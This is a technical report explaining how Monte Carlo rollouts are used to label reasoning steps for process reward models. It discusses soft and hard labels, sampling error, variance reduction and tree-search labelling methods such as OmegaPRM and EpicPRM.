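# Monte Carlo rollout estimates of step value in process reward model training, and their use as a diagnostic

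## Reasoning steps, rollouts and the value of a partial solution

A rollout estimate measures how promising a partly written solution is. A language model receives a problem and the first few lines of a solution, then finishes the solution many times. The estimate is the fraction of those attempts that end in the right answer. This is a Monte Carlo method because it averages many random trials to approximate a value that nobody can calculate exactly.

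Researchers use these fractions instead of human grades to train models that grade mathematical reasoning line by line. They also use a similar procedure to find which lines of a model's reasoning its final answer depends on.

### Steps and sampling

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a mathematics problem, it can answer straight away or write out its working first, which generally gives better answers. To grade or study the working, researchers divide it into steps, using different conventions for where a step ends. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) trained their model to put each step on its own line. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) divided the working into sentences instead, because a paragraph is more likely to combine several steps and a single token is less coherent as a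 unit. The solutions they studied averaged 144 sentences, so dividing the working finely also multiplies the computation needed for anything done once per step. In the rest of this report, a step is one unit of written reasoning, whether a sentence or a paragraph, and a prefix is the problem together with all the steps written so far.

At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most probable ones. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so a prefix has, in principle, exactly one continuation. At temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Values in between, such as the 0.6 that Bogdan and colleagues used, favour the likelier tokens more than temperature 1 does. At any temperature above zero, one prefix can lead to many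 different continuations, some of which reach a correct answer and some of which don't. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) centres its argument on the idea that a model defines a distribution over many possible lines of reasoning, and that any one written solution is a single draw from it.

The model that writes the reasoning is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy for this setting as a map from the problem and the steps so far to a next step.

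### Models that grade reasoning

An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained to score a whole solution by whether its final answer is right, while a process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step. ORM labels are easy to produce because a program can compare the final answer with an answer key, but no such key exists for the intermediate steps.

The extra effort may be worthwhile because a solution can reach the right answer through wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. A model trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% of final answers wrong, and a model trained only on whether its final answers were correct got a similar 23.5% wrong. But when people read the solutions that had reached the right answer, they found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the first model's solutions and 19.8% of the second's.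 Both of these figures have wide margins of error because the raters often disagreed.

The simplest use of a reward model is choosing among finished solutions. In a test called Best-of-N, the policy writes N solutions, the reward model picks one, and the score is how often the picked answer is right. Lightman and colleagues drew 1,860 solutions per problem for 500 problems from MATH, a harder mathematics dataset. Their PRM's picks were right on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for their ORM and 69.6% for a majority vote among the answers. Because a PRM gives many scores per solution, they multiplied the scores together; taking the lowest score instead gave 77.6%. The two reward models had different training data, so the gap does not isolate the effect of step-level labels. Step-level labels also did better in a smaller experiment with matched data, although the labels in that experiment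 came from the large PRM and not from people.

A PRM can also steer a solution while the policy is still writing it. In one of the procedures that Uesato and colleagues used to produce training examples, the policy proposed 96 candidate next steps, the one with the highest PRM score was kept, and the process repeated. In early trials at test time, choosing step by step gave a final-answer error one or two percentage points higher than choosing among whole solutions. Finally, a PRM can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, at the end of every step instead of once at the end of the solution. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this method to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when the reward came from an ORM.

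All of this needs step labels, and few people can supply them. Uesato and colleagues asked 91 candidates to find the first major mistake in each of four solutions. Only 21 got at least three right, and the team later discarded the work of four of those 21 because they disagreed too often with the others. The remaining labels covered 1,560 solutions.

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, worked on a much larger scale. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, filtered from more than a million labels. In the main phase, labellers first had to pass a 30-question screening test with at least 75% agreement with the researchers' own labels, and the team gave them further test questions unannounced during the work. To limit costs, the team had labellers stop at the first wrong step and mostly showed them solutions that had reached a wrong answer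 but that the current PRM rated highly, since these were the most informative for training. Human labels were still too expensive for the controlled comparisons the team wanted to run, so it used the large PRM to label solutions for those.

Human labels also apply only to the solutions that people read. Those in PRM800K are for solutions written by a version of GPT-4. When Wang and colleagues trained a grader on PRM800K to score solutions from smaller open models, it did worse on MATH than a grader trained on their own automatically labelled data. They attribute this partly to the mismatch between GPT-4's solutions and those of the smaller models, and partly to their own dataset being four times larger.

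### The value of a prefix

The automatic labels came from a change of definition. Wang and colleagues took the quality of a step to be "its potential to deduce the correct answer", and potential is something a computer can measure. A second model, which they named the completer, continues the prefix to a final answer. One such sampled continuation is a rollout. The quantity the rollouts estimate is the step value:

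$$V(\text{prefix}) = P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{prefix}, \text{completer})$$

where the prefix ends in the step under examination.

Step value depends on both the prefix and the completer. The same half-finished solution, if it calls for an unusual trick, might have a value of 0.9 with a strong completer and 0.1 with a weak one. Step value also depends on the sampling temperature, because temperature changes which continuations the completer is likely to write.

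Wang and colleagues saw this dependence when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and compared completers against those labels. Larger completers came closer to the human labels, and a completer trained without the problems being labelled did markedly worse. The completer can be the policy itself or a different model. In that study, models of 7 and 13 billion parameters wrote the solutions, and LLemma-7B completed them.

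In an invented example, a shop sells pencils in boxes of 12. Mia buys 5 boxes and gives away 17 pencils. The problem is to find how many she has left. The policy's first step is "5 boxes of 12 pencils is 60 pencils." The prefix is the problem plus that sentence. The completer generates 8 continuations from it. Six correctly get 43, and two make a subtraction error and get 47. The estimated step value is 6/8 = 0.75.

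That figure is rough. Eight rollouts can yield only nine different estimates (0, 0.125, 0.25 and so on up to 1), and chance strongly affects which one comes out. A prefix whose true value is 0.5 gives six or more successes about one time in seven, and one whose true value is 0.9 gives six or fewer nearly one time in five. The estimate is still unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages to the true value for that completer.

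### Where the method comes from

Backgammon players used rollouts before anyone applied them to written reasoning. To judge a position, they play it out many times with different dice rolls and average the results. Galperin (1994), in *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy*, ran rollouts on parallel supercomputers to improve a program's learned evaluation of positions.

Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, described the general method, which estimates the value of taking an action and then following a fixed policy by averaging the results of many simulated games, and then chooses the action with the best average. The fixed policy corresponds to the completer. One of their simpler networks lost to the strong program TD-Gammon by 0.52 points a game when it chose moves directly, but by only 0.01 when it chose them using rollouts that it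 played out itself. The rollouts took a lot of computation because competing moves often differed in value by about 0.01 points, and telling them apart took about 10,000 trials per move, compared with the 8 per step that Wang and colleagues ran.

Later work generalised the method. In *Algorithms and Bounds for Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration*, Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis (2008) define the rollout estimate as the average total reward over K simulated runs. They analyse methods that use these estimates to make training examples for a classifier. Using rollouts to label steps for a PRM has the same structure. Plaat (2020) notes in the textbook *Learning to Play* that the same family includes Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the strongest Go programs of the 2010s. Wang and colleagues name Monte Carlo tree search as their inspiration.

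The translation to written reasoning is short, and Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection*, set it out. The steps written so far are the state and the next step is the action. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer, 0 for a wrong one, and nothing along the way, so the expected reward from a prefix is just its probability of success. There are no dice either. Adding a given step to a given prefix always produces the same longer prefix, and all the chance lies in which step the model writes. When the policy and the completer are the same model π, it follows that

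$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, V(s + a)$$

where s is a prefix, a is a possible next step and s + a is the prefix with that step added. In words, the value of a prefix is the average value of the prefixes one step further on, weighted by how likely the model is to write each step. If some next steps raise the chance of success, others must lower it.

### Two uses and three questions

The counts serve two purposes. For training, they become the labels a PRM learns from, either as the success fraction (a soft label) or as a yes-or-no value (a hard label). For diagnosis, researchers sample continuations with a step in place and with a different step substituted, then compare the final answers. Bogdan and colleagues did this with 100 rollouts for each version and called the measured shift in answers counterfactual importance.

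The main question in the rest of this report is whether a quantity used to train a model can also be used to check it. Suppose a developer labels steps with rollouts, trains a PRM on the labels, uses the PRM to train a policy, and then wants to know whether the policy reasons soundly. The developer could easily run more rollouts, because the code already exists. But if the completer tends to recover from some kind of bad step, the original labels marked that step as good, the training may have encouraged it, and fresh rollouts from the same completer will mark it as good again. Tesauro and Galperin met a version of this problem in backgammon. They graded their players on about 800 positions that TD-Gammon had already rolled out, and one of the players was built on TD-Gammon. They advised being "somewhat suspicious" of that player's score, since the same network had produced the grades.

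Whether the suspicion is justified depends on the purpose of the check. It may be meant to determine whether a step is correct, whether it helps to reach the right answer, or whether it changed the answer. A step can easily meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

Uesato and colleagues show a model's solution to a problem that asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. The model correctly gets 6 masks a day, then writes the nonsensical claim that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies by 2 and reaches the right answer, 12. A completer starting just after that step would already have the 12 in its input and would presumably succeed nearly every time, so the step value would be high.

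Steps can also be reasonable and true but make hardly any progress. In an early phase of the PRM800K work, labellers kept getting stuck in long runs of such steps. A step can even be correct and on the way to the answer without changing anything. If Mia's completer also reaches 43 six times out of eight from the bare problem, writing down that 5 boxes hold 60 pencils made no visible difference, because the model was going to multiply anyway. Bogdan and colleagues make the same point about calculations in general, which earlier sentences may already have determined.

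Correctness and helpfulness overlap a good deal in simple mathematics. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM, trained only on final answers, agreed with human step labels 85% of the time but with labels based on final answers only 77% of the time. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

The human labels also measure more than correctness. Lightman and colleagues required a "positive" step to be correct and to make progress toward the solution, and used a separate "neutral" label for steps that were merely correct. Uesato and colleagues counted a step as a major mistake if it was false or if it would have to be undone before the right solution could be reached. People also find the judgement hard. When two raters decided whether a solution with the right final answer was free of wrong steps, they agreed 87% of the time, but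 most of that agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34.

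## Turning rollout success rates into step labels

*Math-Shepherd* appeared as a preprint in December 2023 and at a computational linguistics conference in August 2024. Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use its two labelling formulas.

### The procedure

To get solutions to label, *Math-Shepherd* trained two solution-writing models for one pass over the GSM8K and MATH training problems, sampled 15 solutions per problem from each model, and removed duplicates. This left about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. It then split each solution into steps, used LLemma-7B to write N = 8 continuations from the prefix ending in each step, and checked the final answers with a program.

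If K of the N continuations reach the right answer, the step gets one of two labels:

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{K}{N} \qquad\qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } K \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } K = 0 \end{cases}$$

The paper illustrates this with a polynomial problem. The task is to find p(0) + p(4), which is 24, for a polynomial p(x) of degree 4 whose leading coefficient is 1 and three of whose roots are 1, 2 and 3. A model's solution correctly starts with p(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − r) but ends with the answer 20. An ORM would be trained only to score the whole solution as bad. Three continuations from the first step give 24, 24 and 20, so that step gets a soft label of 2/3 and a hard label of 1, which points to an error in a later step.

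The last step of a solution already contains the answer, so every continuation from it ends with the same answer. The step's label is then whether that answer is correct, which is the label an ORM trains on.

The PRM reads the problem and the steps so far and gives each step i a score r between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the PRM to reduce the cross-entropy loss, summed over the T steps of a solution:

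$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \left[\, y_i \log r_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - r_i) \,\right]$$

For a single step, the loss is lowest when the score equals the label. For a group of steps that the PRM cannot tell apart, it is lowest when the score equals their average label, so random errors in individual labels partly cancel. In the pencil example from the previous section, where six of eight continuations succeeded, training on the soft label moves the score towards 0.75, while training on the hard label moves it towards 1.

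The team says it trained on hard labels for convenience. Because a PRM is itself a language model, it can predict a yes-or-no label as one of two special tokens, one for "has potential" and one for "no potential", with no change to its design. To rank finished solutions, the team scored each one by its lowest-scoring step.

Both labels remain in use. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) lists these formulas as the two common options, and *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) describes a PRM trained directly on the success fractions of about 200,000 solutions.

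The rollouts take the most compute. Sun and colleagues built a similar dataset from MATH with 180,000 solutions averaging 7.8 steps, which comes to roughly 11 million continuations at 8 rollouts per step. N is therefore usually small, which affects the two kinds of label differently.

### Sampling error

Suppose the true step value is p. Each rollout succeeds with probability p independently of the others, so K follows a binomial distribution, and the soft label has standard deviation

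$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.18 for 8 rollouts and 0.05 for 100. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. With 8 rollouts, the possible labels are 0.125 apart, so at p = 0.5 the typical error is larger than the gap between neighbouring labels. If two steps both have a true value of 0.5, the difference between their soft labels has a standard deviation of 0.25, so a fall from 6/8 to 4/8 between one step and the next could easily be chance.

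The error shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. Sun and colleagues found that estimated values in their dataset moved towards those extremes as solutions progressed, presumably because by then the model has either solved the problem or gone wrong. Labels on early steps are therefore the noisiest.

A hard label behaves differently. It is 1 unless every rollout fails, so

$$P(y^{\text{hard}} = 1) = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

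| True step value p | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More rollouts make a soft label more accurate, but they change what a hard label means. A step from which the completer succeeds one time in twenty usually gets label 0 at N = 4 and almost always gets label 1 at N = 64. The hard label acts as a noisy threshold on step value, and the value that gives an even chance of a label of 1 falls from 0.16 at N = 4 to 0.08 at N = 8 and 0.01 at N = 64. A report that gives hard labels without N therefore omits part of their definition.

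A small N creates the opposite error, giving label 0 to correct steps. If a problem is so hard that the completer reaches the right answer from a correct step only 20% of the time, that step gets label 0 in 17% of cases at N = 8 and in 41% at N = 4. Raising N reduces this error, but it also gives label 1 to more wrong steps from which the completer occasionally recovers, so no choice of N fixes both errors.

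### Agreement with human labels

*Math-Shepherd* reports what looks like this effect in its own check of label quality. The check used completers of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on the 160 hand-labelled GSM8K steps mentioned earlier, with up to 256 rollouts per step. With the 70-billion-parameter completer and N = 4, hard labels agreed with the human labels on 86% of steps. Agreement fell as N grew further, which the paper attributes to false positives. The formula predicts this decline if some of the wrong steps have small but nonzero values.

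The cross-entropy between soft labels and human labels kept falling as N increased. Some of this improvement is probably mechanical, because cross-entropy is very high for a label of exactly 0 on a correct step, and exact zeros become rarer with more rollouts. Soft labels also cannot fully converge on the human labels, because with unlimited rollouts they converge on p, which is 1 for a correct step only if the completer always reaches the correct answer from there.

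The 86% agreement was measured on 160 steps, so its margin of error is about five percentage points either way. Raw agreement also depends on how many of the steps were correct, since a rule that approves everything scores well when most steps are fine. As a rough baseline, older automatic methods that checked steps against reference solutions agreed with the human labels on at most 76% of steps, compared with 85% for rollouts from a 13-billion-parameter completer at N = 4. Most importantly, the labels that trained the published PRM came from a 7-billion-parameter completer at N = 8, so the 86% doesn't describe them. According to the paper's limitations section, annotation quality rises with N, but this holds for its soft labels and not its hard ones. Later comparisons with human labels, covered further on, used harder problems.

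A much larger dataset, VisualPRM400K, shows how lenient hard labels can be. It contains 3.17 million steps of reasoning about images, each with 16 rollouts. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average success rate is 0.86 and that only 3.57% of steps get a hard label of 0. Li, Huang and colleagues suspected that many steps with only one or two successful rollouts were errors mislabeled as correct because those rollouts got lucky, so they trained PRMs on different quarters of the data and tested them against human step labels.

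Training on a quarter of the data chosen for low success rates, where 12.6% of steps had label 0, worked better than training on a random quarter. A quarter chosen to favour solutions containing both labels worked better still, although slightly fewer of its steps (11.0%) had label 0. Its average success rate was 0.72, compared with 0.60 for the low-success quarter, so it probably contained fewer lucky positives. Li and colleagues then selected solutions using a score that is higher when a solution has a mix of labels and its positive steps have high success rates. Training on 10% of the data chosen this way matched training on the full dataset. At least for hard labels at this scale, bad labels seem to be a bigger problem than too few labels.

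### Soft and hard labels in training

*Math-Shepherd* found no substantial difference between PRMs trained on soft and hard labels, and suggests that the hard labels were already good enough. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) independently developed nearly the same method in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, calling it MiPS, for model-induced process supervision. They chose soft labels, training on the success fraction itself. Their completer was the same model that wrote the solutions, a version of Google's PaLM 2. They ran 8 rollouts per step on MATH and 32 per step on GSM8K and MBPP, a set of beginner programming tasks where each line of code is a step.

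The MiPS team argues that soft labels underestimate a step's correctness, because an imperfect completer sometimes fails after a good step, and that hard labels overestimate it. The soft label is still an unbiased estimate of the step's value for that completer. If they are right, a solution should be scored by its highest-scoring step when the labels are soft and by its lowest-scoring step when they are hard. They tested all four combinations of label type and scoring rule on GSM8K in a scaled-down experiment, with 8 rollouts per step and three 7-billion-parameter models. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. MetaMATH is a set of mathematics training examples.

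| Label, and step that sets the score | Llemma | Llemma trained on MetaMATH | Mistral trained on MetaMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, highest | 54.7 | 72.4 | 80.3 |
| Soft, lowest | 51.2 | 70.1 | 77.8 |
| Hard, highest | 50.2 | 68.9 | 78.1 |
| Hard, lowest | 52.4 | 70.8 | 79.2 |

Soft labels with the highest step score did best every time, beating the *Math-Shepherd* combination of hard labels and the lowest step score by 1.1 to 2.3 points. This conflicts with the *Math-Shepherd* result less than it seems to, because *Math-Shepherd* always used the lowest step score, and with that score soft and hard labels differ here by only 0.7 to 1.4 points.

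In theory, soft and hard labels should lead to the same choice of solution. A PRM with unlimited data and capacity would learn to output p from soft labels and 1 − (1 − p)^N from hard labels. The hard-label score rises whenever p rises, so the same solution would win under both, whether solutions are ranked by their lowest step or their highest. The gaps in the table must come from imperfect training or from chance. One plausible cause is that hard labels spread out low step values and compress high ones. At N = 8, step values of 0.05 and 0.10 become 0.34 and 0.57, which are easy to tell apart, while 0.5 and 0.9 both become more than 0.99. Hard labels would then improve ranking by the lowest step and worsen ranking by the highest, as in the table.

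In the MiPS experiments, the noise also seems to have made the PRM's scores for early steps less useful. Accuracy rose when the team included the scores for the last few steps, but in most experiments it began to drop when they added the early ones. The team attributes this to the difficulty of estimating the value of a very early step, which is consistent with what Sun and colleagues found about early labels. Even so, step labels seem to have made the PRM better at evaluating whole solutions, since choosing solutions by its score for the last step alone gave better results than using an ORM.

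A PRM trained on PaLM 2-S's solutions and rollouts also worked on solutions from other models. It picked correct GSM8K solutions from the larger PaLM 2-L 92.6% of the time, compared with 92.1% for an ORM, and from GPT-3.5 Turbo 89.1% of the time, compared with 88.0%. Because the completer defines the step value, the PRM could have learned only patterns specific to PaLM 2-S. The margins are small, but they suggest that it learned more than that.

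### Early results

*Math-Shepherd*'s PRMs beat the alternatives without human labels. In Best-of-256 tests with solutions from LLaMA2-70B, its PRM picked a correct answer on 93.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 91.8% for an ORM and 88.0% for a majority vote. On the 500-problem MATH subset, the figures were 44.5%, 40.4% and 39.4%. The advantage was smaller with solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-67B, for which the PRM scored 47.0% on MATH, the ORM 45.3% and the majority vote 45.4%. Combining the PRM with the vote raised the score to 48.1%. Step labels helped most when data was scarce. With 10,000 training solutions on GSM8K, the PRM led the ORM by about 4 points.

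Reinforcement learning produced smaller gains on MATH than on GSM8K, which the previous section covered. Mistral-7B rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with PRM rewards and to 31.3% with ORM rewards. LLaMA2-7B rose from 19.2% to 21.6% with PRM rewards and to 20.8% with ORM rewards. A later section discusses whether the PRM was still a useful grader after this training.

MiPS reported similar results. Its PRMs beat ORMs by 0.67 points on GSM8K, 4.16 on MATH and 0.92 on MBPP. On MATH, though, majority voting did slightly better than the PRM. The MiPS team suspects this was because limited computing power forced them to train a PRM smaller than the model that wrote the solutions.

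### Reducing the error of small samples

Since rollouts take a lot of compute, several groups have tried to estimate step value more accurately from the 8 or 16 they already have. This can improve the estimate for a given completer, but averaging can't remove errors caused by the completer's own limitations, which *SCAN* (2025) identifies as the main source of wrong labels.

Sun and colleagues changed the PRM's output to a probability for each of the nine possible success fractions from eight rollouts, and used the probability-weighted average of the fractions as the step's score. In one version, the training target is also a distribution over these fractions. For a step with 6 successes out of 8, the target puts the most weight on 6/8 and less on 5/8 and 7/8, following a bell curve with the binomial variance.

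This raised Best-of-128 accuracy on MATH from 24.4% to 26.4% with DeepSeekMath-7B as the PRM, and from 30.6% to 31.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The PRMs chose among solutions from a weak model, and perfect selection would have scored 49.6%. The gains may have been small partly because most labels in the dataset were near 0 or 1. At exactly 0/8 or 8/8, the bell curve has no width, so the target treats the estimate as certain. But a step with a true value of 0.9 will succeed in all 8 rollouts about 43% of the time.

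The same group then worked on the labels themselves. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, prove that K/N has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate based on those N rollouts alone. Any improvement therefore needs extra information, and some is available for free. The dataset already contains rollouts from the next step of the same solution, and the value of a prefix is the average value of the prefixes one step further on. So they mix the two estimates:

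$$\hat{V}_{\text{mixed}} = c\,\hat{V}(s) + (1 - c)\,\hat{V}(s')$$

where s is the prefix, s′ is the same prefix with the next written step added, and c is a weight between 0 and 1. If V is the true value of s, and W is the variance of the next prefix's value across all the steps the model might have written, their formula for the variance simplifies to

$$c^2\,\frac{V(1-V)}{N} + (1-c)^2\left[\frac{V(1-V)}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,W\right]$$

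The next step's estimate is never more precise than the current step's, because it also depends on which step the model happened to write. But the errors of the two estimates are uncorrelated, so giving the next step's estimate a small weight still makes the label more precise. With V = 0.5, N = 8, and a standard deviation of 0.3 in next-step values, the best weight on the current step's estimate is c = 0.78. This reduces the label's standard deviation from 0.177 to 0.156, about what 10 rollouts from the current step would have given. Sun and colleagues get a similar figure from their own simulation.

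W is unknown in practice, so the method estimates it from the PRM's own predictions, assumes a bell-shaped distribution, and searches a preset list for a weight that lowers the variance. With DeepSeekMath, the method raised Best-of-32 accuracy on MATH from 23.6% to 25.8%, which is 2.8 points above a PRM trained by ordinary regression. With Qwen2.5-Math, it made no difference at Best-of-32 (29.0% in both cases) and added 0.2 points at Best-of-128.

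The mixed label is unbiased only if the completer also wrote the next step, which was not the case in *Math-Shepherd*. A good step also gets a lower label if a blunder follows it. This effect averages out across a large training set, but it makes the mixed label a poor guide to any single step.

In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) leave the labels unchanged and train the PRM to estimate how reliable its own scores are. For each step, the PRM predicts a Beta distribution over possible success probabilities, with mean μ and concentration κ. The standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)), so a score of μ = 0.75 has a standard deviation of 0.19 when κ = 4 and 0.07 when κ = 40. Training favors distributions that make the observed count, K successes out of 16 rollouts, probable.

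They seem to overstate the difference when they present this as a correction to standard training, which they say treats K/N as if it were the true probability. Cross-entropy on a soft label is, up to a constant and a factor of N, the negative log-probability of seeing K successes in N tries. It therefore already accounts for the count being a random sample, and the new element is the concentration.

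The concentration appears to be useful. On four multimodal mathematics benchmarks, Best-of-16 accuracy rose by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points over a standard PRM, depending on the underlying model. Part of the gain may come from the selection rule, since Li and colleagues ranked the new PRM's solutions by average score minus a penalty for uncertain steps, but ranked the standard PRM's by average score alone. For finding wrong steps, they claim only that the new PRM is still as able as a standard one.

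## Tree search and adaptive sampling of steps

Rolling out from every step uses many rollouts and yields little information. When a solution ends in a wrong answer, the labels of most steps largely follow once the step where it went wrong is known. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) at Google used this idea in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* to build a labelling algorithm called OmegaPRM.

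### Binary search for the first error

When a solution with M steps has a wrong final answer, OmegaPRM uses binary search to look for the error. It runs k rollouts from the midpoint. If at least one reaches the right answer, the algorithm treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If none does, it searches the first half. It keeps halving until only one step is left, which takes about k log₂ M rollouts instead of the kM needed to test every step. With 16 steps and k = 8, this is four tests and 32 rollouts instead of 128.

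In an example from the paper, the success rate is 0.25 after step 4, 0.5 after step 6 and 0 after step 7, so step 7 is the first error. Steps 1 to 6 count as correct, although the search tested only the prefixes ending at steps 4 and 6. The steps are cruder units than sentences, because Luo and colleagues aimed for about 16 pieces per solution and allowed cuts anywhere in the text.

The comparison with kM slightly overstates the advantage of binary search, because a labeller could also start at step 1 and stop at the first failure. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, measured both methods on 800 wrong solutions from a dataset that averages ten steps per solution. Working forward took 4,204 tests, while binary search took 2,620, or 38% fewer.

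### How the tree grows

OmegaPRM stores the rollouts from each test and searches some of them in turn. The result is a tree in which each node is a prefix s. A node carries a count N(s) of how often the search has selected it, its success rate MC(s), and a score for each stored rollout r:

$$Q(s,r) = \alpha^{\,1-MC(s)} \cdot \beta^{\,\mathrm{len}(r)/L}$$

Here len(r) is the rollout's length in tokens, and Luo and colleagues set α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and L = 500. The search next takes the rollout with the highest Q(s,r) + U(s), where

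$$U(s) = c\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i N(s_i)}}{1+N(s)}, \qquad c = 0.125$$

and the sum runs over the states in the pool of candidates.

A 250-token rollout scores Q = 0.87 if seven of eight rollouts from its prefix succeeded, and 0.52 if only one did. A 1,000-token rollout from the prefix with seven successes scores 0.74. U is higher for prefixes that the search has rarely selected. After 25 selections in total, it is 0.63 for a prefix that has never been selected and 0.31 for one selected once, so one earlier selection lowers U by nearly as much as a fall in success rate from 7/8 to 1/8 lowers Q for the 250-token rollout.

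The formula favours high-value prefixes because a rollout that fails where most others succeed contains a mistake the model could have avoided. Luo and colleagues expected a PRM to learn most from such mistakes, and they took the idea from Lightman and colleagues' practice of showing labellers convincing wrong solutions. Favouring these prefixes also helps detect errors, because if the completer usually succeeds from a prefix, eight failures in a row after a few more steps are good evidence of an error.

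Q has no term for whether the rollout's answer was wrong, so the requirement of a wrong answer has to come from how candidates are chosen. The pool holds only rollouts from prefixes with 0 < MC(s) < 1, because a prefix with MC(s) = 1 has no wrong answer to investigate, and one with MC(s) = 0 supposedly already contains the error. Each search adds the prefixes tested before the error to the tree and their rollouts to the pool. The process ends after 100 searches per problem or when the pool is empty.

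### The 2024 results

Luo and colleagues report that OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels from MATH training problems, of which they kept a random 1.5 million. They report that the same computation yields 200,000 labels when every step gets its own rollouts. The 75-fold gain in labels produced is hard to account for. Binary search gives a factor of about four at 16 steps, and reusing a stored rollout saves generating only one new solution for every 32 rollouts. Some of the remainder may come from how the two counts define a data point.

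In a weighted majority vote, each of 64 solutions counted in proportion to its score from a PRM trained on the success fractions (soft labels). Gemini Pro's accuracy rose from 51% to 69.4% on MATH500, the 500-problem MATH subset, and from 86.4% to 93.6% on GSM8K. Gemma 2 27B started lower, at 42.3% on MATH500 and 74.0% on GSM8K, and reached 58.2% and 92.2% respectively.

Most of these gains came from voting. With Gemini Pro, an unweighted vote among the same number of solutions scored 67.2% on MATH500 and 92.7% on GSM8K. The PRM added 2.2 points on MATH500, or 11 problems, and 0.9 on GSM8K. With Gemma, it added 3.5 and 1.6 points respectively. A PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K reached 67.6% with Gemini Pro on MATH500, compared with 69.4% for the one trained on automatic labels. The automatic labels were therefore at least competitive with human ones for this purpose.

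### When the search finds the wrong step

Binary search assumes that a positive success rate means no error has occurred so far and that a rate of zero means one has. Luo and colleagues state this assumption, but either part of it can be false.

Suppose that in a 16-step solution, step 5 contains a slip that the completer repairs in 30% of rollouts, and step 11 contains a mistake that it never repairs. The search starts at step 8, where at least one of eight rollouts succeeds 94% of the time, and then moves to later steps. All rollouts from step 12 fail, at least one from step 10 very probably succeeds, and all from step 11 fail. In 89% of runs the search reports step 11 as the first error, and steps 5 to 10 all count as correct. Rolling out from every step with hard labels would mislabel those six steps nearly as often. Sun, Du and colleagues show a real case in which step 6 of a solution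 is plainly wrong and the completer still reaches the right answer.

Suppose the problem is hard, steps 1 to 12 are correct, and step 13 is the first error. The completer succeeds 10% of the time from step 8 and 60% of the time from step 12, when most of the solution is complete. In 43% of runs, all eight rollouts from step 8 fail. The search then considers only earlier steps, so it places the error at step 8 or earlier and marks at least five correct steps as wrong. This failure is worse with binary search than with full labelling, which would also run rollouts from step 12 and contradict the result at step 8.

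The risk also grows with the number of tests. To find an error in step 16, the search needs at least one successful completion from each of the prefixes ending at steps 8, 12, 14 and 15. If the completer succeeds 20% of the time from each prefix, all four tests pass in 48% of runs. Luo and colleagues removed problems that were too hard or too easy for the model, to reduce both kinds of error, but filtering whole problems can't remove difficult passages within the problems that remain.

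### Spending rollouts where they are needed

Sun, Du and colleagues changed both the search and the test in their method, EpicPRM. It counts a prefix as wrong if the completer's success rate from that prefix is at most half its rate from the bare problem. If the completer solves a problem 90% of the time, a step that cuts the rate to 30% now fails, while on a problem it solves 10% of the time, a prefix passes with any rate above 5%. The team chose the factor of one half after comparing ratios with human labels on 1,000 PRM800K steps, including some wrong steps that still led to correct answers.

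EpicPRM also varies the number of rollouts. Starting from the problem alone, with no solution steps, it runs 16 rollouts and adds more until at least ten have succeeded. It moves the first test earlier for hard problems and later for easy ones, because the first error tended to come sooner on hard problems in a set of 22,000 wrong solutions. If rollouts were used to locate those errors, part of that pattern may have come from the failure described above, in which the first error is placed too early.

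On the same 800 wrong solutions, the full method used 70,400 rollouts, compared with 133,780 for plain binary search and 209,810 for the forward search. Moving the starting point reduced the number of tests by only 3%. Nearly all of the reduction in rollouts came from running fewer per test. The two alternatives used a fixed 48 per test, far more than OmegaPRM's eight.

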